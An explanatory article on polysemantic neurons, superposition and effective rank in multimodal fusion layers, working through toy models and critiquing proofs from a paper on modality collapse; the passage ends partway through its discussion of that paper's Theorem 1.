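# Polysemantic features in multimodal fusion layers

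## What are polysemantic neurons, superposition and fusion layers?

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images and captions, or a patient's notes and blood tests. Most of these networks combine their inputs in layers with a fixed number of artificial neurons, units that each compute one number. A neuron in such a layer can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as a phrase in a doctor's note and a blood measurement. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because no single description covers everything that activates them. They are also part of a recent explanation of why some multimodal models neglect part of their input.

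### A risk model with two inputs

Take a hospital model that estimates the chance that a patient will die within 90 days of discharge, using clinical notes (x₁) and laboratory values (x₂). Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, trained models for this task on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from about 180,000 patients. They used six modalities, adding demographics, diagnoses, procedures and medications, but two are enough to show the structure:

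ŷ = g(φ(f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂)))

The encoders f₁ and f₂ are networks that each turn a single modality into a list of numbers. Suppose f₁ produces 300 numbers from the notes and f₂ produces 100 from the laboratory values. The fusion head φ computes a new list, the fused representation, from all 400 numbers together. The classifier g turns that list into a probability for each possible outcome, here death or survival, and ŷ stands for this prediction. During training, the prediction error passes back through g and φ to the encoders, so the laboratory encoder learns what is useful only through the fusion head.

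A neuron in the first layer of φ multiplies each of the 400 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because each neuron receives all 400 numbers, training may make it depend on the notes alone, the laboratory values alone, or any mixture of the two.

### Three ways to share a representation

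Some models that handle two modalities have no fusion head. In *Multimodal Machine Learning*, Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017) distinguished joint from coordinated representations. A joint representation is a single function of all the inputs, f(x₁, …, xₙ), such as the output of the hospital model's fusion head. In a coordinated representation, each modality keeps its own function, and training only pushes their outputs to be similar. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) further divides joint representations by whether encoders process each modality before fusion, as in the hospital model, or the raw inputs are combined almost immediately.

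CLIP, the image-text model of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a familiar example of a coordinated representation. One encoder turns an image into a vector, another turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. Training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. No layer of CLIP receives both an image and a text, so its representation is not joint in the terms of Baltrušaitis and his co-authors, even though the space the vectors share is usually called a joint embedding space.

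Most large models that process both images and text send them through one transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In the most unified design, described by Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, text tokens (words or pieces of words) and image patches enter a single transformer as one sequence, with almost no parameters reserved for either modality. According to *More Than Seeing* (2026), the modalities therefore share parameter capacity throughout training. Many other models keep a separate vision encoder and feed its output into a common transformer. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, count Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 among these.

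Such a transformer holds one vector for each position in the sequence. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately, with the same weights. A feed-forward neuron therefore handles an image patch at one position and a word at another, and it receives both together only to the extent that attention has already carried information from one to the other. Modalities that share a layer can still use different neurons. When Shukor and colleagues gave their transformer several alternative sets of weights, or "experts", and trained a router to choose among them, the experts tended to specialise in one modality, most clearly in the early and last layers.

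In the strict sense, only the fusion head is a fusion layer. It combines the outputs of separate encoders into one representation, and each of its neurons has access to every modality on every input. A shared transformer layer comes close, with the qualification just given. A joint embedding space such as CLIP's does not qualify, so evidence about CLIP neurons applies to fusion heads only by analogy. The labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" are little help here because sources define them differently. Baltrušaitis and his co-authors record "early fusion" as a name for concatenating the features of each modality, but under the definition that Shukor and colleagues use, a model that does this after separate encoders is late fusion.

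### Features and the neurons that respond to them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the note mentions home oxygen" or "potassium is high". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several more precise definitions and were satisfied with none. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has found but people have not. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Any count of the features that share a neuron therefore depends on an unsettled definition.

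Researchers usually model features as directions. The activations of a layer with m neurons form a vector h of m numbers, and the model says that

h = Wf

where f is the list of feature values on the current input (not to be confused with the encoders f₁ and f₂) and W is a table of numbers with one row for each neuron and one column for each feature. Each column of W is a feature direction. To obtain h, multiply each direction by the value of its feature and add up the results. This is an idealisation. A real network does not come with a list of its features, so a researcher has to propose the features and estimate their directions before the formula applies.

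Each row of W describes one neuron. A neuron whose row has a single nonzero entry responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron has nonzero entries for several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers where the architecture makes individual coordinates special, typically by applying an activation function to each one. In other layers the coordinates are an arbitrary choice of axes, so it makes little sense to ask what one of them means.

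Cross-modal polysemanticity occurs when a neuron encodes unrelated features from different modalities, such as home oxygen in the notes and potassium in the blood. A multimodal neuron, by contrast, responds to the same concept in more than one modality. For example, a neuron that reacts both to the words "kidney failure" and to high creatinine, a blood marker of failing kidneys, does what a fusion head is meant to do. Chaudhuri and colleagues call a neuron cross-modally polysemantic if it encodes features from more than one modality, related or not, so their definition also includes neurons that combine two signs of the same illness.

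### Superposition and interference

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons. Superposition is one explanation for it: the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have directions at right angles to one another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, adopt a precise definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. In a layer with fewer dimensions than features, a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

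- **Overlap.** The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other.
- **Readout.** A single decoder, meaning any function that takes h and returns estimates of the features, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance. The measure is R², the share of a feature's variance for which the estimate accounts. A perfect estimate scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

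The readout condition matters because a layer can always squash features together and lose them. Superposition means that they are still there to use.

Features interfere with each other when their directions overlap. Suppose the oxygen feature, with value a, has the direction (1, 0), and the potassium feature, with value b, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Reading the oxygen feature by taking the inner product of h with (1, 0) gives a + 0.6b, where a is the signal and 0.6b is what Shi and colleagues call cross-talk: high potassium makes the note look as if it mentioned oxygen. In this case, taking the inner product with (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly a. But when there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can cancel the cross-talk for all of them, unless the features vary together in a way that leaves fewer independent quantities to recover.

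A nonlinear decoder can do better than a linear one when the features are rarely active. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a one-dimensional layer stores two features as h = a − b, where a and b are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently. The decoder reads a positive h as "a is present" and a negative h as "b is present". It fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are absent. For each feature R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are. A researcher who tested this layer only with a linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect a feature, could therefore conclude that the layer had half lost both features, although both are almost perfectly readable. Whether training produces such codes depends largely on how rarely the features occur together.

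Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of text. The networks represented correlated words in overlapping directions, and this overlap helped reconstruction. For example, the presence of "December" contributed to the estimate for "Christmas". The same could happen between modalities in the hospital model, where a mention of kidney failure and a high creatinine value tend to occur together.

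### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons while every feature keeps a direction to itself. Start with two neurons and two features, with oxygen along the first axis, (1, 0), and potassium along the second, (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Oxygen points along (0.71, 0.71) and potassium along (−0.71, 0.71), and the activations become

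neuron 1 = 0.71a − 0.71b

neuron 2 = 0.71a + 0.71b

Each neuron now responds to both the notes feature and the laboratory feature, so both neurons are cross-modally polysemantic. The two feature directions are still at right angles, with an inner product of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the overlap condition fails and reading along either direction returns its feature exactly, without interference. Rotating back restores the original neurons. As Shi and colleagues point out, changing the axes can change whether neurons are polysemantic without changing the inner products between feature directions.

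The computation a fusion head performs can also make its neurons look polysemantic. If a patient's risk depends on the product of two quantities a and b, a network can compute the product using the identity ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, with some neurons responding to a + b and others to a − b. Varying one quantity at a time would reveal neurons that respond to two unrelated quantities, even though the layer stores only those two and may have more dimensions than it needs. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot establish that a fusion head has too few dimensions. Showing this requires evidence about the feature directions themselves.

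### Rank and effective rank

To see how many dimensions a layer uses, put the fused representations of all patients into a matrix with one row per patient and one column per neuron. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. Rank is a blunt measure, because a direction along which patients barely differ counts as much as one along which they differ greatly. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix record how strongly it extends along each direction, and Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, used them to define a graded version. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all to obtain shares pₖ; then

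effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The quantity inside the brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is greatest when they are equal. Two matrices of rank 2 show the difference:

- Singular values 5 and 5 give shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and an effective rank of 2.
- Singular values 9 and 1 give shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and an effective rank of about 1.38.

The formula varies between papers. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) squares the singular values before computing the shares, which lowers the second result to about 1.07. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

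Effective rank measures how many directions are in use, but it does not count features or detect polysemantic neurons. The layer that stores h = a − b has rank 1 but holds two readable features. Roy and Vetterli proved that rotating a matrix leaves its effective rank unchanged, yet the 45-degree rotation above made every neuron polysemantic. A theory that connects low rank to polysemantic neurons therefore needs a separate argument for the connection.

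### Modality collapse

Modality collapse is the tendency of a trained multimodal model to rely on some of its modalities and ignore the rest. If the hospital model depended on the notes in this way, swapping every patient's laboratory values with those of another patient would hardly change its predictions. The model may then be useless for a new patient whose notes are missing, even if the laboratory values are available. Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute modality collapse to the fusion head, where, they argue, noisy features of one modality (those that carry no information about the outcome) share neurons with predictive features of another.

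However, making little use of a modality is not always a fault. In the research on audio-visual speech recognition that Baltrušaitis and colleagues review, video of the speaker's lips helped mainly when the sound was noisy. It added little to clean sound because both modalities carried the same information. Relying mostly on sound in a quiet room is therefore not a problem, provided that the model can still use the video when the room gets loud.

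## Why would features from two input streams share neurons?

Training tends to give features overlapping directions when the overlap raises the loss less than leaving some of the features out would. This is most likely when a layer has fewer dimensions than there are useful features, and when the features that overlap are rarely active on the same input. Most of the theory concerns features from a single source. It also applies to two streams, such as sound and images, but how much sharing raises the loss then depends on how often a feature of one stream is active at the same time as a feature of the other. Features can also share a neuron by accident, even when the layer has more dimensions than it needs.

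### A toy model of a crowded layer

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass a list of n feature values through a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover the list:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

As before, W has one column wᵢ for each feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction that stores it. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

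L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

summed over the inputs. The importance Iᵢ, which the researchers set by hand, stands for how much a real task would depend on the feature.

To see what the ReLU contributes, remove it. The loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and it is zero for a feature whose direction has length 1. The second penalizes interference, and it grows with any overlap, whether the inner product is positive or negative. Storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers this loss, so the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest.

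The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the reading for another feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ). When the two directions point away from each other, the inner product is negative and the ReLU turns the reading into 0, which is correct. Such an overlap causes errors only when both features are active, and when features are sparse, most inputs have few or no active features.

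Elhage and colleagues showed the consequences with five features of different importance in two dimensions:

- **Dense features.** The two most important features have dedicated dimensions at right angles. The network drops the other three.
- **80% sparsity.** The four most important features form two opposite pairs, with each direction the exact negative of its partner. The network drops the fifth.
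- **90% sparsity.** All five features are stored, and their directions form a pentagon.

The pentagon comes last because a plane has room for at most four directions with no positive inner product between any two of them, so a fifth feature forces some positive interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, which gives unit vectors an inner product of 0.31. A negative bias can cancel this interference, but it also lowers the readings of active features.

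Whether features share a dimension depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. With two features and one dimension, the network can ignore the second feature, store the two in opposite directions, or drop the first and give the second the whole dimension. The best option changes abruptly as sparsity and relative importance vary.

The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, so its coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with h = ReLU(Wf), using ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

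| How often each feature is active | Arrangement in the best network |
|---|---|
| At least half the time | Each neuron responds to one feature |
| About 20% to 50% | The three most important features have their own neurons; three more share two neurons |
| About 5% to 8% | Eight features share the five neurons, all of them polysemantic |
| 4% or less | Each of the ten features uses a different pair of neurons |

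Here polysemantic neurons appear as features become rarer, with no change in the number of features or neurons. A weakness of the second version is that its task does not require an activation function in the hidden layer. Training bypasses the function when possible, for instance by using a hidden bias to keep all the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

### Dividing a layer's capacity

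To measure how much of a dimension each feature receives, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours with an inner product of 0.31 and two more distant features with −0.81, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions. Two opposite pairs and a pentagon both use the full two dimensions of a plane, but the pentagon spreads them over five features instead of four.

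Training then in effect divides a limited capacity among the features. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature with a fractional capacity. A feature has capacity 1 if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature has a whole dimension to itself, and capacity 0 if even its first small share would reduce the loss by less. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns, meaning that each further bit of capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before.

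Scherlis and colleagues worked out when returns diminish in a network that learns a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. They assumed independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k, the average of fᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

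The second sum is again the cost of overlap. It arises because the output of a network with overlapping directions depends on products such as fᵢfⱼ, which have no effect on the correct answer. With an audio and an image feature, this would be a response to the coincidence of a sound and an unrelated object. As k grows, the first sum outweighs the second and overlap becomes relatively cheap. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3 and their importance satisfies

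2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

where λ is a threshold that depends on how crowded the layer is.

For example, suppose a feature equals 1/√p or −1/√p with probability p/2 each, and is 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1 and its kurtosis k is 1/p. If the feature is active half the time, k is 2 and sharing never helps. If it is active 1% of the time, k is 100, and features share dimensions when their importance is between about 0.02λ and λ. The layer does not represent features below this range, and it gives each feature above it a separate dimension.

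These formulas don't depend on where a feature comes from. If a sound encoder and an image encoder feed the same fusion head, their features use the same limited capacity. Features from different streams should then be as likely to share neurons as features from the same stream, provided that they are equally important, equally sparse and independent. The formulas also allow the head to drop features from one stream, without any sharing, because they reduce the loss by less.

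Which features interfere depends partly on the activation function. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when a layer uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks. Features may overlap with others in the same block but not with features in other blocks. The squared-feature network forms one large block, whereas the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues form small ones, such as opposite pairs. A fusion head with small blocks could mix its two streams in some blocks and keep them apart in others.

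### Two kinds of interference

An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of neurons in language models, distinguishes two ways in which overlapping features can interfere with each other. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to register each at its correct strength.

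The hospital example shows why features that occur together are harder to separate than features that alternate. Take the same overlapping directions as before, (1, 0) for home oxygen and (0.6, 0.8) for potassium, and let each feature be either 0 or 1. The reading along the oxygen direction is 1 for oxygen alone, 0.6 for potassium alone and 1.6 for both. One ReLU neuron can handle the alternating cases by computing 2.5 × ReLU(reading − 0.6), which gives 1 for oxygen alone and 0 for potassium alone. But when both are present, it gives 2.5 instead of 1. A correct readout would have to give 1 for readings of both 1 and 1.6, and 0 for a reading of 0.6, which a single ReLU cannot do.

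The two kinds of interference also differ in frequency. If A and B are independent and each is active with probability p, exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p), and both with probability p². At p = 0.01, these are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, so as features become rarer, the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks faster than the benefit. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether features go into superposition.

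The extreme case is a pair of features that never occur together. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since a text is rarely both, later layers can use the context to distinguish which feature activated a neuron.

Features from two modalities can similarly share neurons in a shared transformer layer. Image patches and words occupy different positions, so a visual feature and a textual feature will seldom be active in the same vector unless attention has brought them together. A fusion head doesn't separate features this way, so two features that could share a neuron with little interference in a transformer might interfere much more in a fusion head.

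Whether features can easily share neurons also depends on their type. Gurnee and colleagues argue that continuous features suffer more from interference than binary ones, because a small value of one feature can look like a large value of another. In a hospital model, the exact potassium level would be a poor candidate for sharing because it is continuous and, if every patient has a blood test, always present. A rare phrase in the notes would be a better candidate.

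### An audio feature and an image feature in one dimension

In a hypothetical video model, a single dimension represents two binary features, a siren on the soundtrack (a) and some object or property in the picture (v). The siren has weight +1 and the image feature −1, so h = a − v. The readouts are ReLU(h) for the siren and ReLU(−h) for the image feature.

| Siren | Image feature | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
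|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| absent | present | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| present | present | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the code h = a − b from the discussion of superposition above, now with one feature from each stream. It handles alternating interference perfectly but fails when both features are present, because they cancel. The share of sirens that the model misses is therefore the share that coincide with the image feature:

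- If the image feature is a zebra, present in 1% of clips independently of the siren, the model misses 1% of sirens.
- If it is daylight, present in half of all clips independently of the siren, the model misses half of them.
- If it is a flashing blue light that appears exactly when a siren sounds, the model misses every siren. The value of h is then 0 on every clip, so the dimension carries no information at all.

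The number of features and dimensions is the same in all three cases. Only the rate of co-occurrence differs.

If two features are equally important, training should favor giving them opposite weights on one dimension only when the more common feature accompanies fewer than half of the rarer one's occurrences. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips contain a siren and 100 contain a zebra. About one clip contains both, so sharing the dimension loses one siren and one zebra, while dedicating it to either feature loses all 100 occurrences of the other. Daylight is present in 5,000 clips, so sharing loses 50 sirens and 50 instances of daylight, the same total as the 100 sirens lost by dedicating the dimension to daylight. The flashing light accompanies all 100 sirens, so sharing loses 200 occurrences, while a dedicated dimension loses only 100.

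Now give both features the weight +1, and treat both as signs of one concept, "an emergency vehicle is near". Then h is 1 when the input contains either a siren or a flashing light, and 2 when it contains both. Any positive value means a vehicle is near, and agreement between the streams strengthens the signal. The flashing light was the worst feature to pair with the siren when their weights were opposite, but it is ideal here. Sharing does no harm because there is only one concept to recover, and in a layer with neurons the result would be a multimodal neuron, not a polysemantic one. The dimension no longer records which stream supplied the evidence, but this matters only for tasks that depend on the source, such as detecting a false soundtrack.

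Two features can have equal weights without having the same meaning. If the siren and the zebra both had weight +1, a value of 1 could mean either, and no readout could tell them apart. Training can still produce nearly equal weights. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Tom McGrath for the two-feature toy model without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be about 0.71 each, even though the features are independent.

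### Co-occurrence within and between streams

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on features that were always active together but had unrelated values. The networks placed these features at right angles when there was enough room, and side by side when there was less. With even less room, they stored only what was in effect the sum of the two features. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

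One of these experiments closely resembles a model with two input streams. It had 20 features in ten dimensions, divided into two sets of ten, and the features within a set were always active together. The trained network kept the features within each set nearly at right angles to one another. Ten directions at right angles fill a ten-dimensional space, so each set used all ten dimensions, and almost all the overlap was between features from different sets.

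If one set of features came from the soundtrack and the other from the picture, features from different streams would share neurons. This would happen because features occur together more often within a stream than across streams, not because the streams differ in kind. If each set instead held the sounds and sights of one type of event, such as a street or a concert, features from different types of event would share neurons, while the sounds and sights of a street would not share neurons with each other.

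Correlated features can overlap helpfully instead of ending up at right angles, as related words did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute such differences in arrangement to the distribution of the features and the training objective, and note that the clusters of Prieto and colleagues appeared when the layer was narrow or training penalised large weights. Features that often co-occur across modalities can thus have separate directions, overlap helpfully or merge into one. The training loss increases, however, if two distinct features that often co-occur have opposite directions.

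Overlap between modalities is ambiguous because it can have different causes. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as marine biology and abstract algebra reuse the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, related features such as the days of the week share a subspace that represents their relationships. If a mention of kidney failure and a high creatinine value had overlapping directions in the hospital model, the overlap might well be structural, and removing it could discard useful information.

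Co-occurrence also affects how wide a layer has to be. Even when no two features cancel, too many active features can produce the same vector as a different combination. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue stored as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same vector as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can distinguish them. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours can be active at once.

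Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many binary features can be active at once while ReLU(Wᵀh + b) still identifies all of them. With m dimensions and the most evenly spread directions possible, the readout works for every combination of up to roughly √m active features. If the n features activate at random and the directions are nearly as evenly spread, it works with high probability for up to roughly m/log n active features. If two streams each contribute the same number of active features to a fusion head, the head must handle twice as many as it would for one stream. It then needs about four times as many dimensions to keep the first guarantee and a little over twice as many to keep the second.

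For two streams, co-occurrence across modalities matters as much as the number of features. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that collisions become more common with more modalities, but the harm from each collision depends on how often the features involved are active together.

### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. At the start of training, each feature has random connections to all the neurons. If training includes a penalty that favours sparse activations, the feature's strongest connection grows while the others shrink, until a single neuron represents the feature. Two unrelated features whose strongest connections are initially to the same neuron may both end up represented by it. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental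 polysemanticity and found that noise in the neurons can also produce it.

If each of n features starts with a random one of m neurons as its strongest, any two features share their strongest neuron with probability 1/m, so there should be n(n − 1)/2m such pairs on average. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight pairs. In roughly half of these, the two features have weights of the same sign, and interference tends to move them to different neurons. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so a ReLU readout can separate the features and the sharing can last. If 128 of the features came from sound and 128 from images, about two of the four remaining pairs would be cross-modal. Doubling the number of neurons would halve these figures.

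The basic version of this model presents only one active feature at a time, so features with opposite weights never cancel. With two streams, they could. If features for a siren and a zebra accidentally shared a neuron, they would rarely be active together, so the sharing would cause few errors and might survive training. Sharing between a siren and a flashing light, which often occur together, would cause frequent errors, and training could reduce them by moving one of the features to another neuron. Accidental sharing across modalities should therefore last longest where it causes the fewest errors. This prediction is based on the one-dimensional example, and Lecomte and colleagues did not test it.

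### The missing two-stream model

No published toy model appears to have a shared layer that learns to store features from two separate input streams. The closest match is the synthetic dataset in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), designed to test sparse autoencoders, which are tools for recovering feature directions from activations. It pairs 256-dimensional image and text vectors built from 2,048 concepts. Of these, 1,024 appear in both modalities, 512 only in images and 512 only in text. Each shared concept has one direction in the image vectors and another in the text vectors, and the experimenters set the angle between them.

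The data contain more concepts than dimensions, and both shared and unshared features. But the experimenters sampled the directions at random rather than training a network to learn them, and the image and text vectors stay separate, as in CLIP. The data therefore cannot show whether training would make an image feature and a text feature share a neuron. A direct test would be to train a small fusion head on two streams of known features, keeping the numbers of features and neurons fixed and varying only how often features from one stream occur together with features from the other.

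## How might shared neurons make a model ignore one of its inputs?

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose that a fusion head ignores a modality when noisy features of that modality share neurons with predictive features of another. The noise masks what the modality could contribute, and the head stays in this state because training favours low-rank solutions. They support their account of this collapse with three lemmas and two theorems, and a third theorem concerns a remedy, cross-modal distillation. The mechanism is possible, but the proofs do not establish it, because one key definition contradicts itself and both theorems about collapse rely on steps that fail in simple cases.

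### A noisy input in a shared neuron

Suppose that the notes in the hospital model supply a predictive feature a, and that the laboratory encoder supplies a single number, b + ε, where b is predictive and ε is noise. All three vary independently around 0, a and b with variance 1 and ε with variance 9. The quantity to predict is a + b, and the fusion head has one neuron:

h = a + k(b + ε)

Training sets k. A larger k adds more of the laboratory signal but also more noise, which obscures a. The expected squared error is (1 − k)² + 9k², which reaches its minimum of 0.9 at k = 0.1. This is only slightly better than the error of 1.0 from ignoring the laboratory values. If the encoder had a second output that carried only ε, the head could subtract the noise and predict a + b exactly.

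Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a similar way the head can get stuck. In their account, the head can still change its weights in only one direction, which affects both modalities, so a step that removes noise from one modality also makes the model lose predictive features of the other. The head stays stuck unless the noise gets its own dimension.

In this example, giving the laboratory values a separate neuron would not help, because the best weight for b + ε would still be 0.1. The damage occurs because the encoder combines signal and noise into one number, and the notes play no part in it. If the encoder delivered b and ε as two numbers, even a single shared neuron could weight b by 1 and ε by 0. Ordinary training moves towards such weights. With squared error, the average gradient for the weight u on an independent noise feature is 2uσ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so gradient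 descent shrinks u towards 0. Shared neurons therefore explain collapse only if something prevents the head from reweighting its inputs, which Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute to the low-rank bias of training.

It is also not entirely clear which modality is supposed to collapse. In the paper, it is the one that the noise comes from. In their conference talk, Chaudhuri and colleagues say that noise in a neuron causes the collapse of the modality whose predictive features the neuron should encode. If the noise comes from a different modality, the two versions predict opposite outcomes for the same neuron. The proofs follow the paper's version.

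### Counting cross-modal pairs

Lemma 1 concerns how often neurons mix modalities. Let m be the number of modalities, s the number of outputs of the narrowest encoder, and D the total number of outputs of all encoders. The lemma gives a lower bound on p, the probability that a neuron is cross-modally polysemantic:

p ≥ m(m − 1)s²/D²

Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the fraction of such neurons grows quadratically with the number of modalities. Their proof counts pairs of encoder outputs. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of modalities contains at least s² pairs of outputs. Dividing the total by the number of possible output pairs, about D²/2, gives the bound.

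The counting is correct, but the growth is not quadratic in the most natural case. If all encoders have the same width, D = ms and the bound simplifies to (m − 1)/m, which levels off below 1. With unequal widths it can be very loose:

| Encoder widths | Bound in Lemma 1 | Actual share of cross-modal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 512, 512 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 512, 512, 512 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five encoders of 512 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
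| 512, 64 | 0.025 | 0.20 |
| 512, 512, 64 | 0.021 | 0.55 |

Adding an encoder of width 64 to two of width 512 lowers the bound from 0.50 to 0.021, although the actual share of cross-modal pairs rises slightly. Quadratic growth requires D and s to stay fixed while the number of modalities increases, so the wider encoders would have to shrink as new ones were added.

A more serious problem is that the proof's bound does not depend on the width of the fusion head. The bound is the same for a head with ten neurons and one with ten thousand, yet the number of neurons matters in both kinds of sharing described earlier, sharing caused by crowding and sharing that arises by accident.

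The proof shows that if a neuron encodes exactly two features, and these are two encoder outputs drawn at random, they come from different modalities with at least the stated probability. It does not establish whether a neuron encodes two features. The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful, since co-occurrence strongly affected which features overlapped in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

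### Why noise would pair with signal

A collision between two predictive features would not produce the proposed masking by noise. Lemma 3 is meant to show that collisions between noisy and predictive features are more likely. It assumes that the modalities complement each other, which Chaudhuri and colleagues express as an upper limit K on the summed inner products between the features of one modality and those of another. Under this assumption, the lemma compares a predictive feature z and a noisy feature ε from the same modality:

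(Σ z·w)/(Σ ε·w) ≤ 1

where the sums run over the weight vectors w that represent a different modality. In words, the noisy feature overlaps with the other modality's neurons at least as much as the predictive feature does.

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that noisy features are close to random and can therefore become entangled with almost any neuron. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how well a space of limited dimension can preserve the distances between many points, and infer that ε·w is at least K while z·w is below K. But random directions in a large space tend to be nearly at right angles. In 400 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.05, with either sign equally likely. Randomness therefore makes ε·w small and gives no reason for it to exceed K. Because positive and negative inner products tend to cancel,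 the denominator Σ ε·w can also be close to zero or negative, and the ratio can take almost any value.

The assumption has a similar weakness, because a limit on a sum does not limit each of its terms. For example, inner products of 5 and −6 add up to −1, although one of them is large. Inner products also measure how similar two directions are, not whether two features carry different information about the label.

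The proof leaves out training, even though training determines the weights. Overfitting is a better reason to expect noise in the neurons. In a sample of 100 patients, a pure noise feature typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the outcome by chance, so a network can reduce its training loss by using it. With 180,000 patients, the typical correlation is about 0.002. If overfitting is the cause, noise should be a problem mainly when there are few patients or very many noisy features, but Lemma 3 does not include this condition.

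### Features that cancel each other

Theorem 1 describes the masking itself. It applies to what Chaudhuri and colleagues call conjugate features, two features z and z* of the same modality that can cancel each other. At least one of them must have some predictive value, and together they must satisfy

I(z; y) + I(z*; y) = 0 and I(zz*; y) = 0

Here I(z; y) is the mutual information between z and the label y, which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. Mutual information is never negative, so the sum can be zero only if both terms are zero. But then neither feature has any predictive value, which contradicts the requirement that at least one does. Read literally, the definition excludes every pair of features, so a theorem about conjugate features applies to none.

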